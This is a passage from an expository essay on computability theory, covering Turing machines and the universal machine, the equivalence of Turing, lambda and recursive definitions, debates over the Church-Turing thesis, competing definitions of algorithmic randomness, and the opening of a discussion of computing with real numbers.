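| q₂ | blank | 1 | none | q₃ |

In q₁ the machine travels to the end of the number, and in q₂ it carries. It stops in q₃, for which the table has no lines. Here is its run on 1011, which is 11 in binary, with brackets around the scanned square:

| Moves so far | Tape | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1] 0 1 1 | q₁ |
| 1 | 1 [0] 1 1 | q₁ |
| 2 | 1 0 [1] 1 | q₁ |
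| 3 | 1 0 1 [1] | q₁ |
| 4 | 1 0 1 1 [ ] | q₁ |
| 5 | 1 0 1 [1] | q₂ |
| 6 | 1 0 [1] 0 | q₂ |
| 7 | 1 [0] 0 0 | q₂ |
| 8 | 1 [1] 0 0 | q₃ |

The tape now holds 1100, which is 12. If we start with 111, the carrying runs past the last digit and the machine prints a 1 on the blank square beyond it, which gives 1000. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes Turing's own tape as infinite in one direction only, so on his machine we would have to leave a blank square in front of the number.)

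Six lines are enough for numbers of any length, because the digits stay on the tape and the state records only the current stage of the work.

Turing meant his own machines to run forever, printing the binary digits of a real number. His first example prints 010101…, which is one third in binary. To get a function of whole numbers from a sequence, he counts the 1s between each 0 and the next. For instance, 0110111101111110… gives 2, 4, 6 and so on, so it represents doubling. Today's definitions usually let the machine stop with the answer on its tape, which gives the same class of functions.

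### One machine that can imitate all the others

So far every function needs a machine of its own. Turing showed that a single machine, the universal machine, can do the work of all of them if its tape carries the table of the machine it is to imitate. Tables can mention any number of states, whereas the universal machine has a fixed alphabet, so Turing spells the states out. He writes qᵢ as D followed by i copies of A. The symbols are D for a blank, DC for 0 and DCC for 1. In our table, the line that changes a 1 to a 0 while carrying becomes

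DAA DCC DC L DAA

that is, "in q₂, scanning 1, print 0, move left, go to q₂". Putting 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A, C, D and L turns this line into the number 311322324311. With a few more digits for the other moves and for the semicolons between lines, the whole table becomes one number, just as formulas do in Gödel numbering.

After the table comes a record of the imitated machine's situation, which consists of its tape with its state written next to the scanned symbol. The universal machine then repeats this cycle:

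1. It marks the state and scanned symbol in the latest record.
2. It compares them, letter by letter, with the beginning of each line of the table until it finds a match.
3. It marks the rest of the matching line, which gives the symbol to print, the move and the next state.
4. If the line prints a 0 or a 1 as a new digit of the answer, it prints that digit too.
5. It writes a new record at the end of the tape, with the changes made, and erases its marks.

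The universal machine has a fixed number of states, but it can imitate machines with millions more. Turing had claimed that a person can always write more on the tape instead of having more complicated states of mind, and the universal machine proves the equivalent claim for machines.

The universal machine belongs to the class of machines it imitates. The primitive recursive functions have no such member, since by the diagonal argument no function in that class can imitate all the others. As with the partial recursive functions, having a universal member means that some machines run forever without giving an answer.

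Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. We can call a machine good if it does. Suppose a machine could test any machine's number and report whether that machine is good. We could then build a machine H that tests the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whenever H finds the rth good machine, it uses the universal machine to work out that machine's first r digits, and prints the last of them. H never gets stuck, because every test ends and a good machine always has another digit to print. So H is good, and it will eventually reach its own number. If H is the rth good machine, it must then print its own rth digit. To find that digit, it has to work out its own first r digits, which means following the same instructions again. H repeats these steps forever without printing the digit, so it is not good. This contradiction shows that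 the test cannot exist.

From this Turing derived that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore also decide which machines ever print a 0. Since no machine can do that, Turing answered the Entscheidungsproblem in the negative.

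### Proving that machines agree with the earlier definitions

Kleene had already proved that every general recursive function is λ-definable. To show that Turing machines compute the same class, we also need to prove that a machine can compute every λ-definable function and that every function a machine computes is general recursive. Each class is then contained in the next, and the last in the first, so all three are equal.

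Suppose that a term F of the lambda calculus defines a function f. Given n, a machine can write down F applied to the numeral for n and start rewriting. It finds an abstraction applied to an argument and copies the argument into the places where the variable stood, much as the universal machine marks and copies parts of its tape. Turing writes the variables as x, x′, x″ and so on, because the calculus has infinitely many variables and the machine has only finitely many symbols. A term may have several places to rewrite, and some choices lead to rewriting that never ends. Turing first describes a machine that waits for an outside operator to choose, then replaces the operator with a routine that tries every finite series of choices in turn. Some series leads to the numeral for f(n), because F defines f, and the theorem about normal forms guarantees that none leads to a different numeral.

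The proof in the other direction turns a machine's run into arithmetic. Let 0, 1 and 2 stand for the blank, the digit 0 and the digit 1. Read the part of the tape to the left of the scanned square as a number in base 3, with the nearest square as the units, and do the same on the right. Four numbers then describe the whole situation:

(state, left part, scanned symbol, right part)

After six moves of the run above, the tape was 1 0 [1] 0 and the state q₂. The left part is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, so the situation is (2, 7, 2, 1). The next move prints a 0, goes left and stays in q₂. In numbers:

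- The new right part is 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, since the printed 0, with code 1, is now the nearest square on the right.
- Dividing the old left part, 7, by 3 gives 2 remainder 1. The remainder is the newly scanned symbol and the 2 is the new left part.

The result is (2, 2, 1, 4), which describes 1 [0] 0 0 in state q₂, matching the run. Every move consists of simple arithmetic like this and one lookup in a finite table, so the function that maps each situation to the next is primitive recursive.

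With the prime-number code for lists, the situation (2, 7, 2, 1) becomes 2³ × 3⁸ × 5³ × 7² = 321,489,000. The list of all the situations in a run becomes a single, far larger number y. Let T(e, x, y) mean that y codes a complete run of machine number e on the input x. To check this, a clerk makes sure that the run starts correctly, that each situation follows from the one before by the table, and that the machine stops at the last one. All of this is routine work of bounded length, so T is primitive recursive. If the machine computes f, then

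f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))

where minimization finds the halting run and U reads the answer off its final tape. If the machine never stops on x, f has no value there.

This is Kleene's normal form again, with a machine's run in place of a derivation from equations. The choice of machine hardly matters. ProofWiki's *Kleene's Normal Form Theorem*, for example, starts from a machine that stores whole numbers in registers instead of symbols on a tape.

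Turing published his proof in two stages. The journal received his 1936 paper in May, and he added an appendix, dated 28 August, that covers machines and the lambda calculus but not the general recursive functions. The appendix, which he called an outline, explains how a machine can carry out the rewriting of lambda calculus formulas. For the converse, Turing numbers the successive situations of a machine and states that the function from each number to the next is λ-definable, but adds "I omit the proof of this". *Computability and λ-definability* (Turing 1937) supplies the missing proof. It shows that every λ-definable function is computable by a machine and that every machine-computable function is general recursive, and it relies on Kleene for the result that every general recursive function is λ-definable.

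### Post's worker and Church's review

Emil Post had meanwhile reached almost the same definition. His *Finite Combinatory Processes* (1936) describes a worker in an endless row of boxes, each of which is empty or contains a single stroke. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box to the right or left, and check whether the present box is marked. The worker follows a numbered list of directions. Each direction either tells the worker to stop or specifies one of these actions and which direction to follow next. After a check, the next direction can depend on the result.

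Post writes a positive integer n as a row of n strokes, beginning in the box just right of the starting point. Four directions are then enough to add one:

1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box has a mark, follow direction 1. If not, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

The numbered directions correspond to Turing's states. Post allows only one kind of mark, but this isn't a real restriction because a group of boxes can represent one symbol. For our adding machine, two boxes per symbol are enough, with both empty for a blank, only the left one marked for 0, and both marked for 1.

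According to an editor's note to the paper, Post wrote it entirely independently of Turing. He did know Church's work, which he cites by page. Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, find it surprising that his analysis is so similar to Turing's. The similarity makes the two analyses easy to prove equivalent, and the surprise is mostly that two people thought of the same thing.

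Post expected that his worker could compute the general recursive functions and no others, but he did not prove it. He suggested in a footnote how to state the comparison exactly. Unlike Turing, he did not argue that a person has no other kinds of step to take. He planned instead to describe wider and wider kinds of mental work and show that each reduces to the worker's operations on boxes. He called the claim that his formulation covers every method of solving problems a "working hypothesis", which he thought would become a natural law if the plan succeeded.

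Church reviewed both papers in 1937. Church, in *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, introduced the name "Turing machine" and compared the three definitions, whose equivalence he took as established. General recursiveness and λ-definability, he wrote, are better suited to use within a system of symbolic logic. But Turing's definition makes the match with the ordinary notion of effectiveness "evident immediately", whereas the other two require some theorems first. This is a generous verdict from someone who had proposed the other two himself, and who also pointed out that his own paper had anticipated Turing's result about uncomputable sequences. (He added that Turing's proof about the Entscheidungsproblem needed some corrections of detail.)

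Church's summary leaves out most of Turing's reasoning about a person computing by hand. Church begins with any computing machine that takes up a finite space and has working parts of finite size, and says that Turing's further restrictions obviously lose no generality. A human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions then counts as one kind of Turing machine. Turing had argued in the opposite order, from the person to the machine. He justified his limits by what a person can distinguish and remember, and these reasons do not automatically apply to every device of finite size.

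In his review of Post's paper, Church objected to the phrase "working hypothesis". He argued that the ordinary notion of effectiveness has no exact definition, so a hypothesis about it has no exact meaning. He preferred to define effectiveness as computability by a finite machine, which would leave no hypothesis to test. Post had already criticized Church's earlier definition because he thought it disguised a discovery about the limits of human mathematical powers and made people forget that the discovery needs "continual verification".

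Church is right that nobody can prove a hypothesis about an undefined notion, but people can still test one. If someone found a function that every logician agreed a clerk could calculate, and proved that no Turing machine computes it, Post's hypothesis would be false and logicians would have good reason to give up Church's definition.

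## What agreement among definitions proves

By the end of 1937, logicians had proved that the general recursive, λ-definable and Turing-computable functions are one class. The theorem compares exact definitions only with each other, so it cannot show by itself that the class contains every function a clerk could calculate. Logicians have used the argument from convergence to fill that gap. People who started from different ideas arrived at the same class, and the best explanation seems to be that it is the class they were all trying to define.

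Church made this argument in a 1936 footnote, which names the two definitions as λ-definability and recursiveness. He wrote that the equivalence of two such different definitions "adds to the strength of the reasons" he gave later in the paper, so he treated it as an addition to his argument from single steps. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen 2026) takes the two definitions to be λ-definability and Turing machines, but Church presented his paper in April 1935, a year before Turing's reached a journal. The difference matters because λ-definability and recursiveness, the two Princeton definitions, were much less independent of each other than Turing's was of either.

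Chen quotes two later statements of the argument. Kleene wrote in his 1952 textbook that when several very different notions lead to the same class of functions, this is "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". He gave less weight to agreement between variants of one definition, such as versions of the lambda calculus with slightly different rules. Gödel said in a 1946 lecture at Princeton that Turing's concept owed its importance largely to being absolute, "not depending on the formalism chosen". Kennedy (2013), in *On formalism freeness*, reads the lecture as a call to find definitions of provability and definability that are absolute in the same way. Provability depends on the formalism, because a statement that one system of axioms can't prove may be an axiom of another. But by Church's argument about systems of logic, a stronger system yields no new calculable functions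 as long as its rules are recursive.

Kleene called the class "fundamental", and Gödel explained why the concept is important. A class can be fundamental and important without being the class of effectively calculable functions.

### The same mistake made several times

The primitive recursive functions also have definitions that look very different but agree. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied programs that can set a number to zero, copy it, add one to it, and repeat a block of instructions a number of times fixed before the repetition starts. They proved that these programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. If logicians in 1925 had known only these two definitions, they could have used the argument from convergence to defend this class as the computable functions, even though it leaves out Ackermann's function. Both definitions require a limit on every repetition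 in advance, and we can't tell from their agreement that this requirement is a mistake.

In 1965 the logician Georg Kreisel objected that agreement among the accepted definitions of computability does not rule out a systematic error that they all share. If a shop adjusts five different scales against the same faulty weight, the scales will all give the same wrong reading for each parcel.

Church had already noticed a fault that his two definitions might share. An example is the rule that takes an even number greater than 2 and finds the least prime that leaves a prime when subtracted from it. For 28, the clerk rejects 2 and 3, which leave 26 and 25, and answers 5, which leaves 23. The search always ends if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured, but nobody has proved this. If the conjecture is true, the rule defines a recursive function, even if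 no one finds a proof. Some mathematicians would refuse to call the rule an effective method until they had a constructive proof, one that shows how to find the answer in every case.

In another footnote, Church told such readers to understand "there exists" in his definition constructively, and left it to them to say what that meant. He added that the same applies to λ-definability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Péter argued in 1959 that this reading makes the definition circular as an account of what is constructively computable. Most logicians see no error here. But the agreement of the definitions isn't evidence against one, because they all treat the disputed point the same way.

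### How much the definitions had in common

Kleene worked on both of the Princeton definitions. He developed λ-definability with Church, who also credits him with the main differences between Gödel's version of recursiveness and the one in Church's paper. But the two ideas had separate origins, recursiveness in Herbrand's letter and λ-definability in Church's system of logic. Church reports that he had asked whether λ-definability captures effective calculability before Gödel raised the same question about recursiveness.

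A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this kind of dependence can matter. Suppose that anyone who tries to define effective calculability has a 1/2 chance of picking the right class and a 1/10 chance of picking each of five wrong ones. If two people work independently, the chance that both are right is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, and the chance that they agree on a wrong class is 5 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.05. So if they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.25/0.30, or 83%.

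Now suppose that the second person copies the first person's approach with probability r, and so gets the same class, right or wrong. Otherwise the second person works independently. Then

- the chance that they agree and are right is 0.5 × (r + 0.5(1 − r));
- the chance that they agree and are wrong is 0.5 × (r + 0.1(1 − r)).

| r | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Chance of being right if they agree |
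|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

With r at 0.8, agreement raises the chance of being right only from 50% to 52%. If a third person copies the first with the same probability and also agrees, the chance rises to 55%. If the third person instead works independently and agrees, it rises to 85%. Turing was like this independent third person, because he had his definition before he heard of Church's.

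Kreisel's objection applies even if nobody copies. Suppose two people work independently but there is only one wrong class, which each picks with probability 1/2. They are then as likely to agree on the wrong class as on the right one, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Besides working independently, they must use approaches that are likely to go wrong in different ways. Turing's and Church's approaches did differ, since Turing started from what a person can see and remember, and Church from a notation for functions. Both assumed that calculation proceeds in separate steps by finitely many instructions, but that assumption is part of what "effective method" means.

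The agreement also depends on which definitions we count. In a 1935 abstract that Chen quotes, Church claimed that other plausible definitions turn out to be either equivalent to recursiveness or weaker, so he did not claim that every definition agreed. Herbrand's wording, on its ordinary reading, gives a larger class. Logicians had good reasons to set these other classes aside. For example, the primitive recursive functions are too few because they leave out Ackermann's function, which a clerk can calculate.

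In a more recent case, the definition itself changed. Chen recounts how Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined a quantum version of the Turing machine in 1993 without restricting the numbers, called amplitudes, that govern its moves. Leonard Adleman and two colleagues later proved that such machines can decide questions that no ordinary Turing machine can. For instance, the ith digit of an amplitude could record whether the ith Turing machine halts. In 1997 Bernstein and Vazirani published a version that allows only efficiently computable amplitudes, and these machines compute the same functions as Turing's. The change was sensible, since a finite list of instructions can't contain an infinite table of answers. But when people revise a definition because it goes beyond Turing's class, its later agreement with that class is not independent evidence.

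### What convinced Gödel

Gödel's change of mind might seem to show that agreement was not enough for a careful logician. He called Church's proposal to identify effective calculability with λ-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kleene's view that he seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. Later he described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". The dates make the lesson less clear:

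| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| around autumn 1933 | Gödel rejects Church's proposal in conversation (Chen's dating) |
| 1934 | Gödel defines the general recursive functions in his lectures, but is not convinced that they include every possible recursion |
| April 1935 | Church presents his paper |
| November 1935 | Church describes the earlier conversation in a letter to Kleene |
| 1936 | Church and Kleene publish their equivalence proofs, and Turing's paper reaches a journal |

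Gödel made his objection before he gave the definition that was later found to agree with λ-definability. He was judging a single proposal, so we cannot infer from his objection what he thought of the argument from convergence.

The time between the equivalence proof and Turing's paper is more relevant. If Gödel knew of the proof and was still unconvinced, then agreement between the two Princeton definitions was not enough for him. But that period lasted about a year at most, and the evidence about it is a cautious inference that Kleene made more than forty years later. Gödel's 1946 lecture suggests that he did value agreement, though for a different purpose. Turing's analysis had persuaded him that the definition was right, and he thought the concept was important because it did not depend on any formalism.

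### Proving the thesis from axioms

Several logicians have since taken up Gödel's suggestion of starting from axioms. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) describes the dispute over whether a proof from axioms could establish the thesis. Critics object that it only moves the doubt from the thesis to the axioms. Defenders reply that every proof in mathematics starts from axioms. They are right, but a proof of the thesis is only helpful if its axioms are easier to judge than the thesis itself.

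Gandy proposed axioms for machines in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980). The axioms require a machine to work in separate steps and to be built from parts of limited size. In each step, a part can be affected only by its immediate surroundings. Gandy proved that no such machine can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot, even if many of its parts work at once. Church had asserted something close to this without proof in his review of Turing. Sieg later turned Turing's limits on the human calculator into axioms.

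Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich's *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (2008) begins with algorithms. They make four assumptions, which are roughly these:

1. An algorithm goes through a series of states, each of which determines the next.
2. A state consists of some objects and operations on them, and it doesn't matter what the objects are made of.
3. A fixed, finite list of expressions contains everything the algorithm needs to look up in order to take a step.
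4. At the start, only basic operations such as those of arithmetic are available, along with the input.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is an example. It keeps replacing the pair (a, b) by b and the remainder when a is divided by b, until the second number is 0:

(48, 18) → (18, 12) → (12, 6) → (6, 0)

The answer is 6. Each step depends only on whether b is 0 and on the remainder, however large the numbers are, so the method satisfies the third assumption. Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that algorithms that satisfy all four assumptions compute only recursive functions.

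The fourth assumption is the easiest to doubt. Without it, an algorithm could start with an operation that reports whether any given Turing machine halts, and still satisfy the other three. Someone who shares Gandy's worry about new kinds of rule can therefore reject it, and the proof contains no argument against doing so. But they must then say which non-recursive basic operation a clerk can perform. The proof is more useful than agreement against Kreisel's objection because any error must lie in one of its four stated assumptions.

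Saul Kripke (2013), in *The Church-Turing "Thesis" as a Special Corollary of Gödel's Completeness Theorem*, relies on a different premise. He takes a calculation to be a kind of deduction and assumes that people can express its steps in first-order logic. Suppose we have written a clerk's instructions for a function f as a finite list of first-order statements. To find f(7):

1. The correct equation, f(7) = m, follows logically from the statements.
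2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, there is therefore a formal derivation of it.
3. Checking whether something is a derivation is primitive recursive.
4. So we can search through the possible derivations until we find one that ends in an equation giving f(7).

The search is a minimization, so f is recursive. Church's similar argument had to assume that the rules of the logic were recursive. Kripke's does not, because the rules of first-order logic are known and are plainly recursive. To resist Kripke's argument, one would have to describe a calculation that a clerk can do by rote but that nobody can express in first-order logic. Second-order logic, which can also express claims about all sets of numbers, does not obviously provide one. No mechanical system of rules yields all its valid arguments, so it is hard to see how a clerk could follow them without insight.

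### Whether there was an exact notion to find

Stewart Shapiro argues in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (2006) that "effectively calculable" had no exact boundary before anyone defined it. A term has open texture if its established use leaves some possible cases undecided, as in Turing's example of "vegetable". Ordinary use also left undecided how far we should idealize the clerk. The last value in the table of Ackermann's function has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no clerk could write it out. Logicians decided that the function still counts as calculable, because a clerk could compute it "in principle". On Shapiro's view, decisions like this gradually made the notion exact enough to prove things about. If he is right, the axiomatic proofs can be sound without showing that the term always had this meaning.

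Gödel thought that the exact notion had existed all along, but that before Turing "we had not perceived the sharp concept of mechanical procedures sharply" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His view easily explains why the definitions agree, whereas Shapiro has to explain why people who separately sharpened a vague notion drew the same boundary. One reason may be that they had the same purpose. The clerk's supply of paper and time doesn't matter for deciding whether Hilbert's problem has a solution. So agreement is good evidence that there is little choice about where to draw the boundary once we ignore such limits, but much weaker evidence that we have to ignore them.

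László Kalmár, a Hungarian logician, went further than Shapiro. In a passage that Boker and Dershowitz quote, he says that effective calculability must remain a "pre-mathematical" concept because what falls under it will keep changing as mathematics develops. In ninety years, however, nobody has found a nonrecursive function that logicians agree a clerk could calculate.

Post's call for "continual verification" would lead us to keep checking that record, for example against new models of computation. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that certain cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours, can carry out any computation. Matthew Cook later proved this for one of them, Rule 110, which shows that even a very simple system can compute everything a Turing machine can. But Chen also quotes Hartley Rogers, who wrote a standard textbook and observed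 that any model meeting certain general and reasonable conditions can be proved to compute only recursive functions. Such a model is bound to pass, so its agreement adds almost nothing. A more serious test would look for a step that a clerk could take but that breaks one of the conditions.

### What mathematicians use agreement for

Chen leaves the justification of the thesis to a sequel and describes practical uses of agreement. It can suggest conjectures, as when Post expected his worker to compute exactly the recursive functions. It also lets mathematicians describe a procedure in ordinary words and trust that someone could turn it into a formal program. This works even without an informal notion for the definitions to capture. For example, some logicians study computations that run for infinitely many steps, which no clerk could carry out, and rely on the agreement among several definitions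 of these computations when they write informal proofs.

Chen's third use, which he calls "Coding Invariance", is to show that a result does not depend on how we code things as numbers or strings. For example, it is usually hard to work out whether a route along a country's roads can visit every town exactly once. But if the code for each map lists the towns in the order of such a route whenever there is one, we only have to check whether each town has a road to the next. The problem looks easy because whoever coded the map had already solved it. If a result holds for every reasonable coding, we can rule out this kind of trick.

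Chen uses the distinction to settle a dispute about what mathematicians mean when they write "by Church's thesis" in a proof. Some authors say the phrase only saves them from writing out routine details. Luca San Mauro, a philosopher of mathematics, replies that proofs in computability theory often leave the numbering of programs unspecified and are still complete, because the result holds for every acceptable numbering. Chen argues that both are right, since one side is talking about informal proofs and the other about coding.

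Codings also matter when we ask whether two models of computation really agree. Jay and Vergara (2014), in *Confusion in the Church-Turing Thesis*, argue that two models can each simulate the other without being equivalent. One model simulates another if some coding ρ turns the other model's inputs into its own, so that for each function f₁ of the other model it has a function f₂ with

f₂(ρ(x)) = ρ(f₁(x)).

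The lambda calculus and the recursive functions can simulate each other in this sense. But no term of the lambda calculus can decide, for every pair of terms in normal form, whether they are the same, although a Turing machine can do this by comparing the written terms symbol by symbol.

The reason is easiest to see in combinatory logic, a close relative of the lambda calculus that has two basic operators, K and S, with the rules

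- Kxy = x
- Sxyz = xz(yz)

The terms SKK and SKS are different, and neither can be simplified by itself. Applied to any x, though, they give the same result:

- SKKx = Kx(Kx) = x
- SKSx = Kx(Sx) = x

SKK and SKS both return their input unchanged, and both translate to the same function in the lambda calculus. If a term gave "same" for SKK and SKK but "different" for SKK and SKS, then "same" and "different" would be equal in the lambda calculus, which they are not.

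Jay and Vergara accept that the models agree on functions of natural numbers, so their argument does not affect the theorems of 1936 and 1937. Their argument also depends on the input given to the lambda calculus. The lambda calculus can compare two terms if it is given their Gödel numbers instead of the terms themselves, because comparing numbers is recursive. A Turing machine always works on the written form of a term, while a term of the lambda calculus can only apply another term and use the result.

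## Randomness, real-number computation and fast computation

The definitions of the 1930s agree on which functions of whole numbers a clerk could calculate. Logicians and computer scientists have since tried to define related notions, including random sequences, computation with real numbers and fast computation. The definitions of some of these notions also agree, but others still have rival definitions. Agreement seems to depend mostly on whether the definitions accept the same kind of input and whether the people who propose them agree on how far to idealize whoever does the calculation.

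### Three definitions of a random sequence

If we toss a fair coin forever and write down 0 or 1 each time, every particular sequence has probability zero. That includes 000000…, which nobody would call random. So we can't use probability alone to decide which sequences are random.

*Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) recounts that in 1940 Church proposed calling a sequence random if the proportion of 1s approaches a limit, and approaches the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a computable rule selects. But *Randomness* (2015) reports that Jean Ville showed some sequences meet this kind of condition and still fail basic statistical tests. In one such sequence, the proportion of 1s approaches ½ but never drops below it, which would almost never happen with coin tosses.

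Three later approaches are easiest to compare on one example, a sequence in which a coin flip decides each odd-numbered bit and each even-numbered bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11… The sequence is plainly not random, even though half of its bits come from a coin.

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf defined randomness using statistical tests. Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, define a Martin-Löf test as a series of sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃, … in which Uᵢ has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. For each set, a single program must be able to list the finite beginnings that put a sequence into it, and the same program must work for all the sets. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uᵢ. For example, let Uᵢ contain the sequences whose first i pairs each consist of two equal bits. Uᵢ then has probability 2⁻ⁱ, and our example sequence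 fails because it belongs to every Uᵢ. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test.

Another approach equates randomness with incompressibility. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. A string of 50,000 ones has a very short program, but most strings do not. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, because there aren't enough short programs to go round. In our example, a program can print the first 2i bits from little more than i bits, since it only needs the coin tosses. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that a sequence A is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

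K(first n bits of A) ≥ n − c.

The theorem requires that no program be the beginning of another. Without this rule, a program's length conveys information beyond its bits, and Martin-Löf found that no infinite sequence then meets the theorem's condition.

Schnorr also characterized randomness by betting. A martingale is a function d that gives a gambler's capital after each finite string σ of bits. The game is fair, so the present capital is the average of the two possible next amounts:

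d(σ) = (d(σ0) + d(σ1)) / 2.

On our sequence, a gambler can skip the odd-numbered bits and bet everything that each even-numbered bit copies the one before it. A gambler who starts with 1 unit has 2ⁱ units after i pairs of bits. Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if no gambler of a certain kind can win unlimited amounts on it.

A gambler can profit from any sequence that fails a test. Let dᵢ(σ) be the probability that a sequence beginning with σ belongs to Uᵢ, and treat it as the gambler's capital after seeing σ. The game is fair because dᵢ(σ) is the average of its values after the two possible next bits. The capital starts at 2⁻ⁱ or less and reaches 1 once the bits seen so far guarantee membership of Uᵢ. A gambler who plays d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on all at once therefore needs a starting capital of at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. On a sequence that belongs to every Uᵢ,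 the capital in each game eventually reaches 1, so the total grows without limit.

The three approaches start from different ideas (that a random sequence is typical, that it has no pattern, and that it is unpredictable), but their definitions are equivalent. Some researchers therefore claim that Martin-Löf randomness is the correct definition of randomness, just as Turing computability is the correct definition of effective calculability. The mathematician Cristian Calude proposed a "randomness hypothesis" of this sort, which *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* bases directly on the equivalence.

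### Why randomness has several definitions

A program can list the beginnings that lead into Uᵢ, but we may never know when the list is complete. The gambler above can therefore approximate dᵢ(σ) only from below, with estimates that may rise later. Schnorr saw no good reason to accept strategies that we can approximate from below but not from above. If we allow only computable martingales, we get the computably random sequences.

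He also objected that winnings can grow without limit but so slowly that the gambler never notices. A sequence is Schnorr random if no computable strategy succeeds on it, where success means that the winnings keep reaching some computable target that grows without limit. Each restriction makes success harder for the gambler and so lets more sequences count as random. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds.

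Two sequences are Turing equivalent if each can be computed from the other. André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn proved that a sequence A is equivalent in this sense to one that is computably random but not Martin-Löf random if and only if A can be used to compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable function. The same condition determines whether A is equivalent to a sequence that is Schnorr random but not computably random.

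There is also a reason to want a stricter definition. Gregory Chaitin defined the number Ω as the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. The binary digits of Ω are Martin-Löf random, yet anyone who had them all could work out which programs halt. Someone who thinks random digits shouldn't contain answers to mathematical problems can use stronger tests, which may consult a complete list of the programs that halt. Sequences that pass these tests are called 2-random, and Ω fails them. Still stronger tests define 3-random sequences, and so on.

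In his dissertation, Steven Kautz showed that the definitions by tests, compression and betting agree at each of these levels. Schnorr randomness also has equivalent definitions by tests and by betting. This weakens the argument from convergence, because the same kind of agreement supports infinitely many different classes, and they can't all be the correct one.

A definition of randomness based on computable betting must still specify which strategies are allowed. A Kolmogorov–Loveland strategy is a computable strategy that can bet on the bits in any order, using the bits already seen to choose the next one. Petrović (2022), in *Betting strategies with bounded splits*, describes it as a well-known open question whether the sequences that defeat all such strategies are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*,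 report a proof that they are not. They build sequences in which rules fix whether certain groups of bits have an even or odd sum. A single Martin-Löf test detects these rules, but the groups are chosen from such long lists of candidates that a gambler seldom stakes much on a bit whose value the rules already fix. If the proof is correct, being able to bet in any order does not make up for the restriction to computable strategies.

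In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), the philosopher and logician Christopher Porter rejects the search for a single correct definition of randomness. He argues against judging definitions by whether they capture an intuitive conception, and proposes asking instead whether a definition captures what is typical in the sense of some theorem that holds "almost everywhere" (with exceptions of total probability zero).

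Calculus has many such theorems. One says that a function on an interval that never decreases has a definite slope at almost every point. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and Nies proved that the points where every computable function of this kind has a slope are exactly the computably random numbers. For computable functions that may rise and fall, but only by a finite total amount, the points where every such function has a slope are exactly the Martin-Löf random numbers. Each definition is right for one of the theorems, so the mathematics doesn't require us to choose between them.

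Porter (2021), in *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness*, also denies that the equivalence of the definitions is evidence that they capture the intuitive conception. The results about stronger and weaker tests support him. Martin-Löf randomness is especially convenient, since a single universal test can replace all Martin-Löf tests and the sequences that pass it obey the standard laws of probability, but this doesn't make it the only acceptable definition. In the 1930s logicians could decide which resources a method could use by considering what the clerk could do, whereas the ordinary idea of randomness doesn't specify how powerful a tester may be.

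### Two theories of computing with real numbers

Turing intended to write a paper on computable functions of a real variable but never did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. There are now two main theories of such functions, and they differ on whether some very simple functions are computable. The difficulty is that a clerk can read an input like the whole number 17 but can't read all the digits of an arbitrary real number.

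In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale described a machine that avoids this difficulty by storing real numbers exactly. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide or compare two of them in a single step. It can compute the step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, with one comparison.

But the machine can't compute the exponential function eˣ. Along any one path through its program, it only does arithmetic, so its output is one polynomial in x divided by another. Such a fraction equals eˣ for at most finitely many values of x. The program's finite paths can be listed, so there are only countably many of them, and the machine gives the right answer for at most countably many x. By Cantor's theorem, that leaves out almost all real numbers.

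The other theory works with approximations. The program never receives x itself, but it can ask for a fraction as close to x as it likes. For any n, it must then produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x). Braverman and Cook (2008), in *Computing over the Reals*, show how this works for eˣ when x lies between −1 and 1. The program asks for x to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾ and adds up the terms of

1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + …

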